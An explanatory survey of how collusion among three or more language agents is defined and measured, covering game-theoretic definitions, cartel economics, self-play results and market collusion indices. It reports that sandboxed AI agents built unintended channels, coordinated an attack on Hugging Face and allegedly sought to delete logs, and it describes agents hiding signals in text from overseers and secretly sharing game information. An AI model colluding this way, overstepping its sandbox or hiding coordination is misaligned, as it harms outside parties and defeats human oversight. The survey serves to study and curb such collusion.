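# Measuring and penalising collusion among three or more language agents

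## What does it mean for language agents to collude?

Collusion is coordination by a group that benefits its members, or serves some aim of theirs, at the expense of others or of the group's assigned task. For example, firms collude when they fix prices, rig bids or divide a market among themselves, and customers lose the benefit of competition. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) starts from such human cases and considers which remedies might carry over to language agents, which are language models that act repeatedly in an environment through messages, tool calls or moves in a game. When three or more of these agents interact, two can work together against a third.

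*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the main ways multi-agent systems fail. Roughly, agents miscoordinate when they share a goal but get in each other's way, come into conflict when their goals differ, and collude when they cooperate successfully but should not have. Researchers disagree about how to test whether agents should not have cooperated.

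### Games, payoffs and coalitions

Most of the proposed tests borrow from game theory, so here is a small example game with invented numbers. Four agents, A, B, C and D, have four jobs to do, one each, of which two are light and two are heavy. An agent earns 5 points for finishing a job but loses 1 point for the effort of a light job or 3 for a heavy one, which leaves it with 4 or 2. A public lottery assigns the jobs. If two agents claim the same job, neither earns anything.

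The four agents are the players. A strategy is a player's full plan of action, such as "claim whatever job the lottery gives me", and a payoff is what the player ends up with, which here is points minus effort. In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add to zero, so whatever one player gains the others lose. The job game is general-sum because the agents earn 12 points in total if every job has one taker, and fewer if they clash.

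A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. It is an equilibrium for all the agents to follow the lottery, because every other job already has a taker and an agent who switches will only cause a clash. Games often have several equilibria. Suppose A and B ignore the lottery, always claim the light jobs and leave the heavy ones to C and D. C would do better on a light job, but both have takers, so this is an equilibrium too.

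A coalition is any group of two or more players who choose their actions jointly, and the other players are outsiders. Measuring what a coalition has achieved requires a baseline, which is how the same agents would behave without collusion. With the lottery as the baseline, each agent can expect 3 points. If A and B agree to take the light jobs, they earn 4 each and C and D earn 2 each. The coalition gain is the members' joint payoff minus their joint payoff under the baseline, so here it is 8 − 6 = 2 points.

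Language agents fit this picture loosely. They can write anything to one another, so they can make promises or threats without a special move in the game. They may also have memory. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents whose conversations persist on shared channels, where a pact can outlast the exchange that produced it. A system also often contains several copies of one model. Two copies in similar positions may well make similar choices without communicating, which makes it hard to tell an agreement from a shared habit.

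### Collusion judged by payoffs

Formal work on collusion usually starts from the definition in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023), which also tests three ways of changing a game to discourage collusion. People commonly understand collusion to have three parts: a secret agreement to break the rules, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues kept only the last because the harm does not depend on secrecy or intention, and because they did not want to assume that an artificial system can intend anything, according to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026).

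Their setting is a partially observable stochastic game, which is a game in many steps where chance and the players' actions change the situation and each player sees only part of it. A joint policy $\pi$ is a strategy for every player. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, restate the definition using player $k$'s expected return,

$$U^k(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r^k_t\Big],$$

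where $r^k_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight. Now take a set $C$ of at least two colluders and a set $V$ of at least one victim, with no player in both. A joint policy $\pi'$ is *weakly collusive* relative to the baseline $\pi$ if and only if

$$U^j(\pi') > U^j(\pi) \text{ for every } j \in C, \qquad U^i(\pi') < U^i(\pi) \text{ for every } i \in V.$$

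It is *strongly collusive* if, in addition, $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are both Nash equilibria. The extra condition makes the pact stable, since no player can gain by leaving it unilaterally. A weakly collusive pact may collapse as soon as one player acts in its own interest.

The pact between A and B is weakly collusive, since they go from 3 points to 4 while C and D go from 3 to 2. It is also strongly collusive, because both the lottery and the pact are equilibria. If the rules instead let two agents share a light job and earn 2.5 each, C could raise its score from 2 by sharing A's job. The pact would then no longer be an equilibrium, so it would be only weakly collusive, although A and B would earn as much as before while it lasted.

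Every colluder has to gain, which is stricter than requiring the coalition to gain in total. If A gained 3 points and B lost 1, the coalition would have gained 2 points without being weakly collusive. The definition is looser about victims, who need not include all the outsiders, so an analyst can look at who lost and name only them.

Zeng and Rudzicz applied the weak version to Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game for four players. They gave two players, Mike and Luke, a secret channel and compared the scores with a baseline that had no channel. Mike and Luke's mean score rose from 10.33 points a game to 31.80, while the mean for the other two players, Lily and Quinn, fell from 3.89 to 3.06. That meets the definition, though the outsiders lost far less than the pair gained. Mike and Luke were already well ahead in the baseline, so a gap between two groups is poor evidence of collusion by itself.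 Zeng and Rudzicz did not apply the strong version because language agents need not play Nash equilibria and checking for one would have taken a separate analysis.

### Two definitions that need no individual payoffs

Plenty of systems have a joint task and no score for each agent. For these, Nakamura and colleagues define collusion as damage to the task. Each agent controls some choices, such as which job to take, and a function $F_n$ scores the complete assignment. A coalition $S$ is $\Delta$-collusive, for some threshold $\Delta > 0$, if

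$$F_n(x^\star) - F_n(\tilde{x}_S \oplus \bar{x}_{-S}) \ge \Delta.$$

Here $x^\star$ is the best assignment, $\tilde{x}_S$ is the coalition's choice, $\bar{x}_{-S}$ is what everyone else does in the baseline, and $\oplus$ joins the two into one assignment. In practice nobody can guarantee the best assignment, so Nakamura and colleagues interpret $x^\star$ as the outcome the system would produce in normal operation.

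The choice of reference can matter a good deal. Suppose each job adds 5 to the team's score, but a heavy job adds only 3 if C or D does it. The best assignment gives A and B the heavy jobs and scores 20. The lottery averages 18, and the pact scores 16. The pact thus lowers the team's score by 4 points relative to the best assignment, but by only 2 relative to the lottery.

This definition does not require the coalition to profit, so it can cover sabotage that earns the saboteurs nothing. Members may pursue a hidden objective $F_c$, or a mixture $(1-\lambda)F_n + \lambda F_c$, where $\lambda$ runs from 0 (fully on task) to 1 (fully on the hidden objective). Later measures of regret, which is how much more a player or the system could have earned with a better choice, build on the same idea. A weakness of the definition is that a pair of incompetent agents also lowers the score. Nakamura and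 colleagues say that a coalition coordinates its choices, but the inequality does not test for coordination.

Rose and colleagues wanted a definition for monitoring agents whose payoffs nobody knows. They object that Foxabbott and colleagues reintroduce intention, because giving each agent a utility assumes its incentives are known, and it is not clear that language models have coherent incentives. This seems right for agents in open deployment. It has less force in Liar's Bar, where $U^k$ is a score under published rules and using it requires no assumption about what Mike wants. They also object that the definition uses fixed labels, though an agent may be a victim at one moment and a colluder at the next, and that it does not require colluders to communicate.

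In their own version an outside party, typically the platform's operator, classes each action as harmful or not. A group of two or more agents colludes at a given time if

1. all its members have communicated with one another by then, whether directly, through intermediaries or by observing one another's past actions, and
2. every member takes the harmful action.

An earlier version of the definition also included a causal condition, which required that the agent would not have done the harmful thing without a message. Rose and colleagues dropped it because a monitor usually cannot rerun events without the message. As a result, two agents that once exchanged greetings and later misbehave for unrelated reasons satisfy the formal conditions.

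### The job game under each definition

The table shows how the definitions apply to variants of the job game, with the lottery as the baseline and assuming the operator considers both ignoring the lottery and skipping a safety check harmful.

| What happens | Weak collusion (Foxabbott and colleagues) | Drop in the joint objective (Nakamura and colleagues) | Communication and harmful action (Rose and colleagues) |
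|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree to take the light jobs; C and D do the heavy ones well | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B agree to take the light jobs; C and D do the heavy ones badly | Yes | Yes, for Δ up to 2 | Yes |
| A and B take the light jobs without any contact; C and D do the heavy ones well | Yes | No | No |
| A and B agree to take the light jobs, then follow the lottery after all | No | No | No |
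| All four agree to skip a safety check, which saves effort and leaves the customer with a faulty product | No, unless the customer counts as a player | Yes, if the objective includes quality | Yes |

When C and D do the heavy work well, the disagreement is about whose loss matters. The team's output is just as good, so an auditor who checks only the task has nothing to report, but C and D are each a point worse off. That may not matter at all if one company owns all four agents, but it probably matters a lot if they work for different owners.

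Nakamura and colleagues found what they call "collusion on paper", in which agents used their messages to plan collusion but then often chose non-collusive actions. None of these definitions counts this as collusion, although an overseer would presumably want to know about it.

### Explicit, tacit and secret collusion

In explicit collusion, the members reach an agreement by communicating. In tacit collusion, they arrive at the same behaviour without an agreement. *The Invisible Handshake* (2025) presents a theoretical model of tacit collusion in which a market maker and a market taker both learn from repeated trading, and studies when prices can drift above the asset's fundamental value without intent or communication. Tacit collusion can be weakly collusive, since weak collusion is defined by payoffs alone. The definition by Rose and colleagues excludes a single simultaneous choice with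 no contact, but if B has watched A take light jobs for ten rounds and starts doing the same, the watching counts as communication.

Secrecy is a separate matter that concerns what an overseer can see. Rose and colleagues use "secret collusion" for covert coordination that is not visible in the agents' transcripts, for example because the agents hide signals in ordinary-looking text. The agents may still be explicit with one another about their agreement.

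Some people would reserve the word "collusion" for secret agreements, as one commenter argues under *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A reply cites a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, confined to sandboxes, built communication channels that nobody had intended and coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face. Investigators found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans, yet people readily called the incident collusion. Another commenter answers that agents scheming to delete logs obviously wanted secrecy. Since the agents' motives are disputed, a definition that required secrecy would leave it unclear whether this serious attack was collusion, which is a good reason not to require it.

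### Cooperation and cheating

The LessWrong post raises a harder objection to the payoff test. Suppose an untrusted agent tries to hack a data centre, and a trusted monitor reports it to a human auditor, who shuts the agent down. The monitor and the human are better off and the agent is worse off, so by the payoff test the monitor and the human have colluded against it. The post concludes that collusion is cooperation that somebody dislikes, and cites Hammond et al., who define collusion as "undesirable cooperation".

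That objection goes a little far, since an observer can check payoffs and messages. But it does show that a formula isn't enough to identify collusion, because someone must also judge whether the losers were entitled to the baseline. In the job game, the lottery gave C and D a fair claim to a chance at light work, whereas the hacker had no claim to the data centre.

Private messages alone do not establish collusion. *COLOSSEUM* gives two examples from a secret channel between agents in a classroom task. In one, an agent tells its partner that it will take a poster job because the job suits its skills, and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. In the other, where the experimenters had prompted the agents to collude, an agent proposes nudging the others towards the posters "so we stay clear of the heavy poster work". Both messages were secret, but only the second was a plan to shift work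 onto the other agents.

Cheating is also different from coalition gain, so an experimenter who counts forbidden disclosures is not measuring that gain. In Liar's Bar each player's hand is private, and Zeng and Rudzicz found that 79.6% of 1,869 secret messages shared hands with a partner, while 73.7% contained a pact not to challenge the partner's plays. Showing a partner hidden cards breaks the privacy rule even if the pair loses. A promise not to challenge reveals no card, but it protects the partner's bluffs at the other players' expense. A lone agent that peeks at someone's hand cheats without colluding.

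### Who can be the victim

Lily and Quinn are outsiders in the game, and their losses appear in the scores. The customers of a price-fixing cartel often have no score, because the players in a pricing game are the sellers. An analyst can count the customers' loss by adding them as players with their own payoffs or by including their loss in the joint objective. A designer's objective can also suffer without any identifiable person losing, as when a team of agents does its work worse than it could have.

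The attack on Hugging Face is hard to fit into any definition of collusion based only on effects on the agents. Rose and colleagues point out that it harmed a company outside the system and left no agent worse off. This conflicts with their own description of collusion as leaving agents outside the group worse off. Their formal conditions avoid the problem by relying on the operator's classification of harmful acts. That works only if the operator recognises the harm, and an operator who has not thought about a particular third party may class the action as harmless.

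## Why do two-player results fail with three or more players?

In a two-player game, the only possible coalition is the pair itself, so if they collude, anyone they harm must be outside the game. With three players, two can collude against the third. Colman writes in a chapter on coalition formation that the sociologist Georg Simmel was apparently the first to point this out. A group of three is also the smallest in which a majority can outvote a member. Game theory's strongest guarantees are for two-player zero-sum games, and most of them fail once a third player joins.

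### Two players in a zero-sum game

Suppose A picks a strategy $x$ and B picks a strategy $y$, where either may be a random mixture of moves. A's expected payoff is $u(x, y)$ and B's is $-u(x, y)$. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which states that in any finite game of this kind

$$\max_x \min_y u(x, y) = \min_y \max_x u(x, y) = v.$$

The left side is the highest payoff A can guarantee, whatever B does. The middle expression is the lowest payoff B can hold A to. Because the two are equal, the game has a single value $v$, and in every Nash equilibrium A's payoff is $v$ and B's is $-v$.

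An equilibrium strategy guarantees this value against any opponent. In rock-paper-scissors the value is 0, the equilibrium strategy is to choose each move with probability 1/3, and no opponent can beat it on average. The players also don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play. If $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ are both equilibria, then so is $(x_1, y_2)$, because $x_1$ guarantees A at least $v$ and $y_2$ limits A to at most $v$. The two players can't gain jointly by colluding, because their payoffs always sum to zero.

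Brown and Sandholm (2019), who built the poker program Pluribus, point out that the superhuman programs for chess, Go and two-player poker all tried to approximate an equilibrium strategy rather than look for weaknesses in particular opponents. This approach is sound when the equilibrium strategy is unbeatable.

The two-player results also require the game to be zero-sum. Suppose two agents in the job game have one light job and one heavy job to share. There is an equilibrium for each way of dividing the jobs, and each agent prefers the one that gives it the light job. If each agent plays its preferred equilibrium, both choose the light job and neither earns anything.

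With three players, it hardly helps that a game is zero-sum. Any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two. The original players still face the same decisions, including any chance to gain together. Brown and Sandholm use this construction to show that finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is at least as hard as finding one of an arbitrary two-player game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

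### The three-person majority game

Von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed the three-person majority game in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. Players A, B and C each name one of the other two. If two players name each other, they get 1/2 each and the third loses 1. Otherwise, everyone gets 0.

Suppose first that everyone names at random. There are eight equally likely combinations. A and B name each other in two of them, A and C in two, and B and C in two, while in the remaining two the names go round in a circle. So A gets 1/2 with probability 1/2, loses 1 with probability 1/4 and otherwise gets 0, which gives an expected payoff of

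$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{4} \cdot 1 = 0,$$

and the same goes for B and C. A can't improve on this by always naming B, for example. B would name A back half the time, which is worth 1/4 on average, but a quarter of the time B and C would name each other, which costs A the same amount. Random naming is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

Now suppose that A and B always name each other. They get 1/2 each and C gets −1, whatever C does. This is also a Nash equilibrium, because neither A nor B can gain by switching. If A named C instead, A would get 1/2 if C was naming A and 0 otherwise, and the same is true for B.

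With random naming as the baseline, the coalition gain is 1 and all of it comes from C. The pact is strongly collusive as Foxabbott and colleagues define it, since both the pact and random naming are equilibria. For the same reason, a test for Nash equilibrium can't reveal the collusion. In a two-player zero-sum game, passing that test would mean that each player gets the value of the game.

C's equilibrium payoff can be 0, −1 or 1/2 depending on who has joined whom, so the game has no single value for C. The most that C can guarantee itself, whatever A and B do, is −1, the worst payoff in the game. The equilibrium strategies are also not interchangeable. Suppose A plays its part of a pact with B, B plays its part of a pact with C, and C plays its part of a pact with A. Each strategy belongs to some equilibrium, but the combination is not an equilibrium, because no two players name each other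 and A could get 1/2 instead of 0 by naming C.

Brown and Sandholm illustrate the same failure with the Lemonade Stand game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and players who each work out an equilibrium separately will probably not end up evenly spaced. Facebook AI gives this example in an article about Pluribus as a case where a player can lose despite playing an exact equilibrium strategy.

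If the players can also pay one another, their payoffs are transferable, and one can ask whether any way of dividing the money would leave every coalition content. Currarini and Marini (2014), in *Coalitional Approaches to Collusive Agreements in Oligopoly Games*, define the core as the set of divisions that give each coalition $S$ at least its worth $w(S)$, which is what the coalition could get without help from the other players. In the majority game a single player can secure only −1, any pair can secure 1, and the three players together always have 0. A division $(z_A, z_B, z_C)$ in the core would have to satisfy

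$$z_A + z_B \ge 1, \quad z_A + z_C \ge 1, \quad z_B + z_C \ge 1, \quad z_A + z_B + z_C = 0.$$

Adding the three inequalities gives $2(z_A + z_B + z_C) \ge 3$. But the left side is 0, so no such division exists and the core is empty.

The outsider can therefore always break a pact by offering one of its members more. If A and B have agreed to keep 1/2 each, C can offer B a payment of 1/4 to change sides. B would then have 3/4, C would have 1/4 instead of −1, and A would lose 1, which gives A a reason to make a better offer in turn. The payoffs do not determine which pair forms. Real agents might stay with their first partner out of habit, but an investigator who has caught A and B colluding once should not assume that the same pair will collude next time.

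### When a cartel loses money

In the majority game a pair always gains by colluding, but in other games an outsider's response can turn the gain into a loss. The standard example is Cournot competition, in which sellers of the same good simultaneously decide how much to produce, and the total determines the price. Let the price minus the cost of a unit be $1 - Q$, where $Q$ is total output. A seller that expects the others to produce $R$ in total earns $q(1 - R - q)$ from producing $q$, which is largest when $q = (1 - R)/2$. With $n$ independent sellers, each produces $1/(n+1)$ in equilibrium and earns $1/(n+1)^2$.

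A cartel chooses its output as if it were one seller. The table compares the outcomes when sellers A and B form a cartel, with and without a third seller, C.

| Sellers in the market | A and B's joint profit when independent | A and B's joint profit as a cartel | C's profit before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2/9 | 1/4 | (no outsider) |
| A, B and C | 1/8 | 1/9 | 1/16, then 1/9 |

In a market with two sellers, a cartel of both is a monopoly and gains. If A and B form a cartel in a market with a third seller, C, the cartel and C compete as if they were the only two sellers, and each earns 1/9. A and B together then earn 1/72 less than they did without the cartel, while C earns 7/144 more.

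Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1980), in *Losses from Merger*, explain such losses in two steps. First, with C's output held at 1/4, the cartel cuts its output from 1/2 to 3/8, which raises the price and increases the cartel's profit from 1/8 to 9/64. Second, C also profits from the higher price and expands. In the new equilibrium, C and the cartel each produce 1/3, and the cartel's profit falls to 1/9, less than the 1/8 it earned before the cutback.

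The cartel earns less than its members did separately, even though it could still produce their combined output. That output is no longer an equilibrium, because the cartel would want to cut back if C stayed at 1/4. The cartel would do better if it could commit to its output before C chose. Under Currarini and Marini's formula for that case, a cartel of two facing one outsider earns 1/8, the same total that A and B earned separately.

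More generally, a cartel of $s$ sellers out of $n$ earns $1/(n-s+2)^2$, and its members used to earn $s/(n+1)^2$ between them. The cartel gains only if

$$(n+1)^2 > s\,(n-s+2)^2.$$

With four sellers, a cartel of three loses, because the right side is 27 and the left side is 25. With five sellers, a cartel of four breaks even, because both sides are 36. Salant and colleagues showed that this share, 80 per cent, is the lowest break-even share for an industry of any size, so a cartel with a smaller share of the sellers always loses. Larger industries can require a higher share. With ten sellers, a cartel of eight still loses, and in a large enough industry even a cartel of 98 per cent of the sellers may lose. Adding members can also increase a cartel's losses before it becomes profitable. With twelve sellers, losses are greatest for a cartel of seven, and the cartel needs ten members to profit.

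All of this assumes identical sellers with constant unit costs, straight-line demand and a single round of competition. Salant and colleagues acknowledge that lower production costs could offset the loss, and that sceptics may doubt whether firms clever enough to merge would ignore their rivals' responses. The result also depends on the outsider expanding when the cartel cuts back. If sellers set prices instead, an outsider may respond to the cartel's higher price by raising its own, which would help the cartel.

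Measuring collusion by the members' payoffs misses the harm that the losing cartel does to buyers. The cartel reduces total output from 3/4 to 2/3, so buyers pay more. Its members also lose, so it is not even weakly collusive, and an experimenter who recorded only the coalition's gain would get a negative number. An experiment with two sellers would never produce this case.

C now earns as much as A and B put together, so each of the three would rather be the outsider. If all three instead joined one cartel, they would share the monopoly profit of 1/4 and earn 1/12 each. Whether a member would leave depends on what it expects the other two to do afterwards. If they go back to competing with each other, the member that left earns 1/16 and is worse off. If they stay together, it earns 1/9 and is better off. Currarini and Marini prove that, with more than two sellers, the core of this game contains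 the equal split under the first expectation and is empty under the second. So a coalition's worth can depend on how all the players have grouped themselves, which is called the coalition structure. This can't happen with two sellers, because only one is left when the other leaves.

### Equilibria that allow for coalitions

Nash equilibrium does not account for what two or more players could gain by changing their strategies together. In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced a stricter requirement called strong equilibrium, in which no coalition can change strategies together in a way that makes every member better off. Single players count as coalitions, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

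Many games have no strong equilibrium. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) prove in *Computing Equilibrium Beyond Unilateral Deviation* that the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players, A and B, each choose whether to cooperate or defect, has none. In each cell below, A's payoff comes before B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| A defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

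Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so a player who cooperates would gain by switching alone. If both defect, neither would gain by switching alone, but by switching to cooperation together they would get 0.6 each instead of 0.2. So every outcome gives some coalition, whether one player or both, a reason to switch. This is still true if the players randomise or follow a shared signal.

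The joint move to cooperation isn't very credible, though, since each player would then want to defect. Coalition-proof equilibrium, which Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston proposed in 1987, disregards such deviations. Its definition starts with single players and works up to larger groups. A single player's deviation counts if the player gains by it. A joint deviation counts only if no smaller group among the deviators would have a credible reason to deviate again. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is therefore coalition-proof, although it is not a strong equilibrium.

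Liu and colleagues note that some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium either, so they look for the strategies that minimise the largest average gain any coalition can make.

Using strong equilibrium as a test for collusion would be a mistake. In the majority game, random naming is not a strong equilibrium, because A and B can each raise their payoff from 0 to 1/2 by deviating together. The pact between A and B is a strong equilibrium, because no player can ever get more than 1/2, so neither A nor B can gain from a new arrangement, and C can achieve nothing alone. The innocent baseline therefore fails the test while the collusive pact passes, and testing for coalition-proofness gives the same result.

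The pact is not a strong equilibrium under Currarini and Marini's stricter definition, in which a coalition will move if one member gains and none loses. A could switch to C without lowering its own payoff, and this would raise C's payoff from −1 to 1/2. Both versions of strong equilibrium concern whether a pattern of play would be stable if the players could make agreements, not whether it harms anyone.

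### What carries over from two players

Some two-player results still hold in larger games. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomise, however many players there are. The minimax theorem also applies when the players of a zero-sum game divide into two camps, because each camp then acts as one player. In the majority game, A and B together can secure 1 against C, and C can secure −1 against A and B. C's guarantee is as valid as in a two-player game, but it gives C very little protection when the other players act together.

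Learning algorithms also keep some of their guarantees. Most strong poker programs learned through counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that improves by self-play (playing against copies of itself). After each simulated hand, the algorithm calculates how much more a player would have earned by acting differently at each decision. It adds the difference to a running total for that action, then chooses actions with high totals more often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of the strategies it has used converges to a Nash equilibrium.

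In any finite game, the algorithm ensures that each player's average regret shrinks towards zero, so in the long run no fixed strategy would have done noticeably better against what the other players actually did. Getting from there to an equilibrium takes one more step. Suppose A and B play a zero-sum game, A earns $\bar{u}$ per round on average, and each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Then no strategy earns A more than $\bar{u} + \varepsilon$ against B's average strategy, and A's average strategy earns at least $\bar{u} - \varepsilon$ whatever B plays. If both players use their average strategies, neither can therefore gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by changing.

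With three players this step fails, even if the game is zero-sum. B and C may have changed their strategies together over the rounds, and averaging each player's strategy separately loses track of which choices coincided. A's average strategy may therefore be a good reply to what B and C actually played but a poor reply to their average strategies.

In practice, counterfactual regret minimisation has had mixed results in three-player games. According to *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (2018), it came very close to an equilibrium in three-player Kuhn poker, a tiny version of the game, but did not converge in the larger Leduc hold'em. Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling (2013), in *Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*, used the algorithm to train poker players, including colluding ones. They note that it has no convergence guarantee in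 three-player games, but that the resulting strategies have performed well. Brown and Sandholm add that in every finite game the algorithm eliminates strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do, and then any actions that become dominated once those are removed.

The most impressive case is Pluribus, which beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Brown and Sandholm computed its basic strategy with a variant of this algorithm and had it search for improvements during play. They chose to judge the program by its results against people rather than aim for a particular equilibrium concept. But poker forbids collusion, and Pluribus plays a fixed strategy that does not adapt to its opponents' tendencies. Its record is good evidence that self-play can work among six players who each play for themselves, but it does not establish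 how Pluribus would do against five opponents acting together.

### Language models in pairs and teams

Language models have abilities that these theorems do not describe, such as guessing what another copy of the same model will do. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether identical copies can coordinate this way in single-round games without messages. They told each of 13 models that the other players were copies of it, and changed the order of the options between trials so that a habit of picking the first one would not look like coordination.

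They scored the players' joint payoff $a$ against three reference points, namely the best possible outcome $O$, the worst possible outcome $W$ and the joint payoff $N$ in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. The score is

$$s = \frac{a - N}{O - N} \text{ if } a \ge N, \qquad s = \frac{a - N}{N - W} \text{ if } a < N,$$

so it runs from −1 for the worst outcome, through 0 for the Nash benchmark, to 1 for the best.

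In two-player games, the two models from large commercial developers almost always beat the benchmark. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven types of game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types and between 0.47 and 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma. The 11 smaller open-weight models varied a great deal, generally doing well when both players had to choose the same action, but with several scoring below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions. Copies that reason alike tend to make the same choice, which hurts them when they need to choose differently.

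In the team games, four to six copies of a model formed two teams. With two actions to choose from, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did best, and DeepSeek-R1 scored as high as 0.59 in a game where both teams earn a reward only if each reaches its own target. Eight of the other open-weight models scored below the benchmark in three of the remaining game types. With three actions, nearly every model scored below the benchmark in nearly every type, and the two best models kept a clearly positive score only in the target game, at 0.24 and 0.21. In the two-player games, scores stayed fairly stable from two actions up to ten. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that a player with one partner has only that partner to predict, while on a team each extra action multiplies the ways teammates might divide themselves.

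This comparison is suggestive but has gaps. To save money, Sinishaw and colleagues did not run Gemini 3.5 Flash or GPT-5.6 Luna on the team games, so the evidence of a drop covers only models with at most 14 billion parameters. The team games also had different rules from the two-player games, so the number of players may not explain the whole difference. And because the benchmark is the worst symmetric equilibrium, a pair can sometimes beat it just by finding a better equilibrium. This cannot happen in the prisoner's dilemma, where any cooperation departs from equilibrium.

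The score also covers everyone's payoffs, so a team that gained only by taking from the other team would not raise it. The experiment measures silent coordination, which a coalition might use, but not collusion against an outsider. Forming a coalition might be harder than coordinating silently. In the majority game, two of three identical copies could pair up only if all three behaved differently according to their positions. The poor scores in games that require different choices suggest that this would be difficult without messages, although names or seating order might make one pair the obvious choice.

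In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) also trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, by self-play on two-player games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a reduced version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Its performance improved by up to 28.7 per cent on harder, related games. The trained model also raised the accuracy of groups of agents working on mathematics and science questions, by about 3.5 percentage points on average in a debate format. Training in pairs can therefore help in other settings, at least where success means getting the right answer.

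Yuan and colleagues warn that larger games would be significantly harder to train on, partly because each agent's environment changes as the others learn. Agents would also have to cope with a more varied population of players, and it would be harder to work out whose actions had produced a result. The two-player games are also of limited use for studying collusion. Tic-tac-toe and two-player poker are zero-sum, so the players gain nothing by cooperating, while in Hanabi the two players share a score and have no reason to compete. None of these games lets an agent practise choosing a partner or noticing that two others have joined forces against it.

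## How is collusion measured in markets run by language agents?

Many experiments on collusion between language agents take place in simulated markets, where the agents set prices and a formula determines how much each one sells. Researchers usually measure collusion there by how far profits have risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, call this the collusion index and define it as

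$$\text{index} = \frac{\bar r - \bar r^N}{\bar r^M - \bar r^N}.$$

Here $\bar r$ is the sellers' average profit per round, $\bar r^N$ is their average profit in the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and $\bar r^M$ is their average profit if one owner set every price to maximise joint profit. The index is 0 under full competition and 100 per cent under full collusion.

In one of their two-seller markets, the competitive payoff is 0.22 and the monopoly payoff is 0.34. Two sellers running a simple learning algorithm earned 0.29 each, so the index is

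$$\frac{0.29 - 0.22}{0.34 - 0.22} = \frac{0.07}{0.12} \approx 58\%.$$

Luo and colleagues round these payoffs to two decimals, so the exact figure could be anywhere from 50 to 67 per cent.

### Benchmarks and partial cartels

To calculate the index, an analyst needs to know what competitive sellers would have earned. Experimenters know this because they chose the costs and the demand formula. In a real market, the analyst has to estimate both, and small errors matter. If the competitive payoff in the example were 0.25 instead of 0.22, the index would be 44 per cent. Sellers with different costs also need separate benchmarks. When Luo and colleagues gave one seller a unit cost of 0.8 and the other a unit cost of 1, the competitive payoffs were 0.31 and 0.17. An analyst who compared the lower-cost seller's competitive payoff with the average of 0.24 would mistake the difference for excess profit.

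The index works best for a cartel of all the sellers, since only that cartel can bring it to 100 per cent. A cartel of some sellers can leave it low. Suppose three sellers, A, B and C, each have a unit cost of 1, and buyers follow the demand formula that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) used in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. Leaving out their scaling factors, seller $i$ sells

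$$q_i = \frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{1 + \sum_j e^{(2-p_j)/0.25}}$$

at price $p_i$, where the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. The table gives the equilibrium of a single round for each way of grouping the sellers.

| Who colludes | Prices of A and B | Price of C | Profit of A and of B | Profit of C | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.37 | 1.37 | 0.1202 | 0.1202 | 0% |
| A and B | 1.54 | 1.43 | 0.1456 | 0.1803 | 28% |
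| All three | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 100% |

A and B coordinate perfectly, yet the index is only 28 per cent. C colludes with nobody but gains the most, because it sells to buyers whom A and B have priced out. An analyst looking for the seller with the most suspicious profits would therefore choose C.

When two of five sellers collude, instead of two of three, the index rises to only 5 per cent, partly because the pact adds about 4 per cent to the pair's profit, compared with 21 per cent in the smaller market. A low index may therefore describe the market as a whole fairly, but it does not rule out a cartel within it. A high average can also mislead. In the Cournot market where A and B's cartel lost money, the index is 56 per cent, entirely because of C's gain.

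Sellers can also collude by dividing up products. Suppose A and B can both sell ten products, each of which earns them a combined profit of 2 under competition and 10 under monopoly. They take one product each and compete on the other eight. The average profit per product is then 3.6, so the index is (3.6 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 20 per cent, although it is 100 per cent on the two products they divided. Calculating the index separately for each product reveals this collusion only if the analyst counts B as a potential seller of A's product. If the analyst instead treats A as a natural monopolist, the competitive and monopoly profits are equal and the index becomes 0/0.

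### Markets without messages

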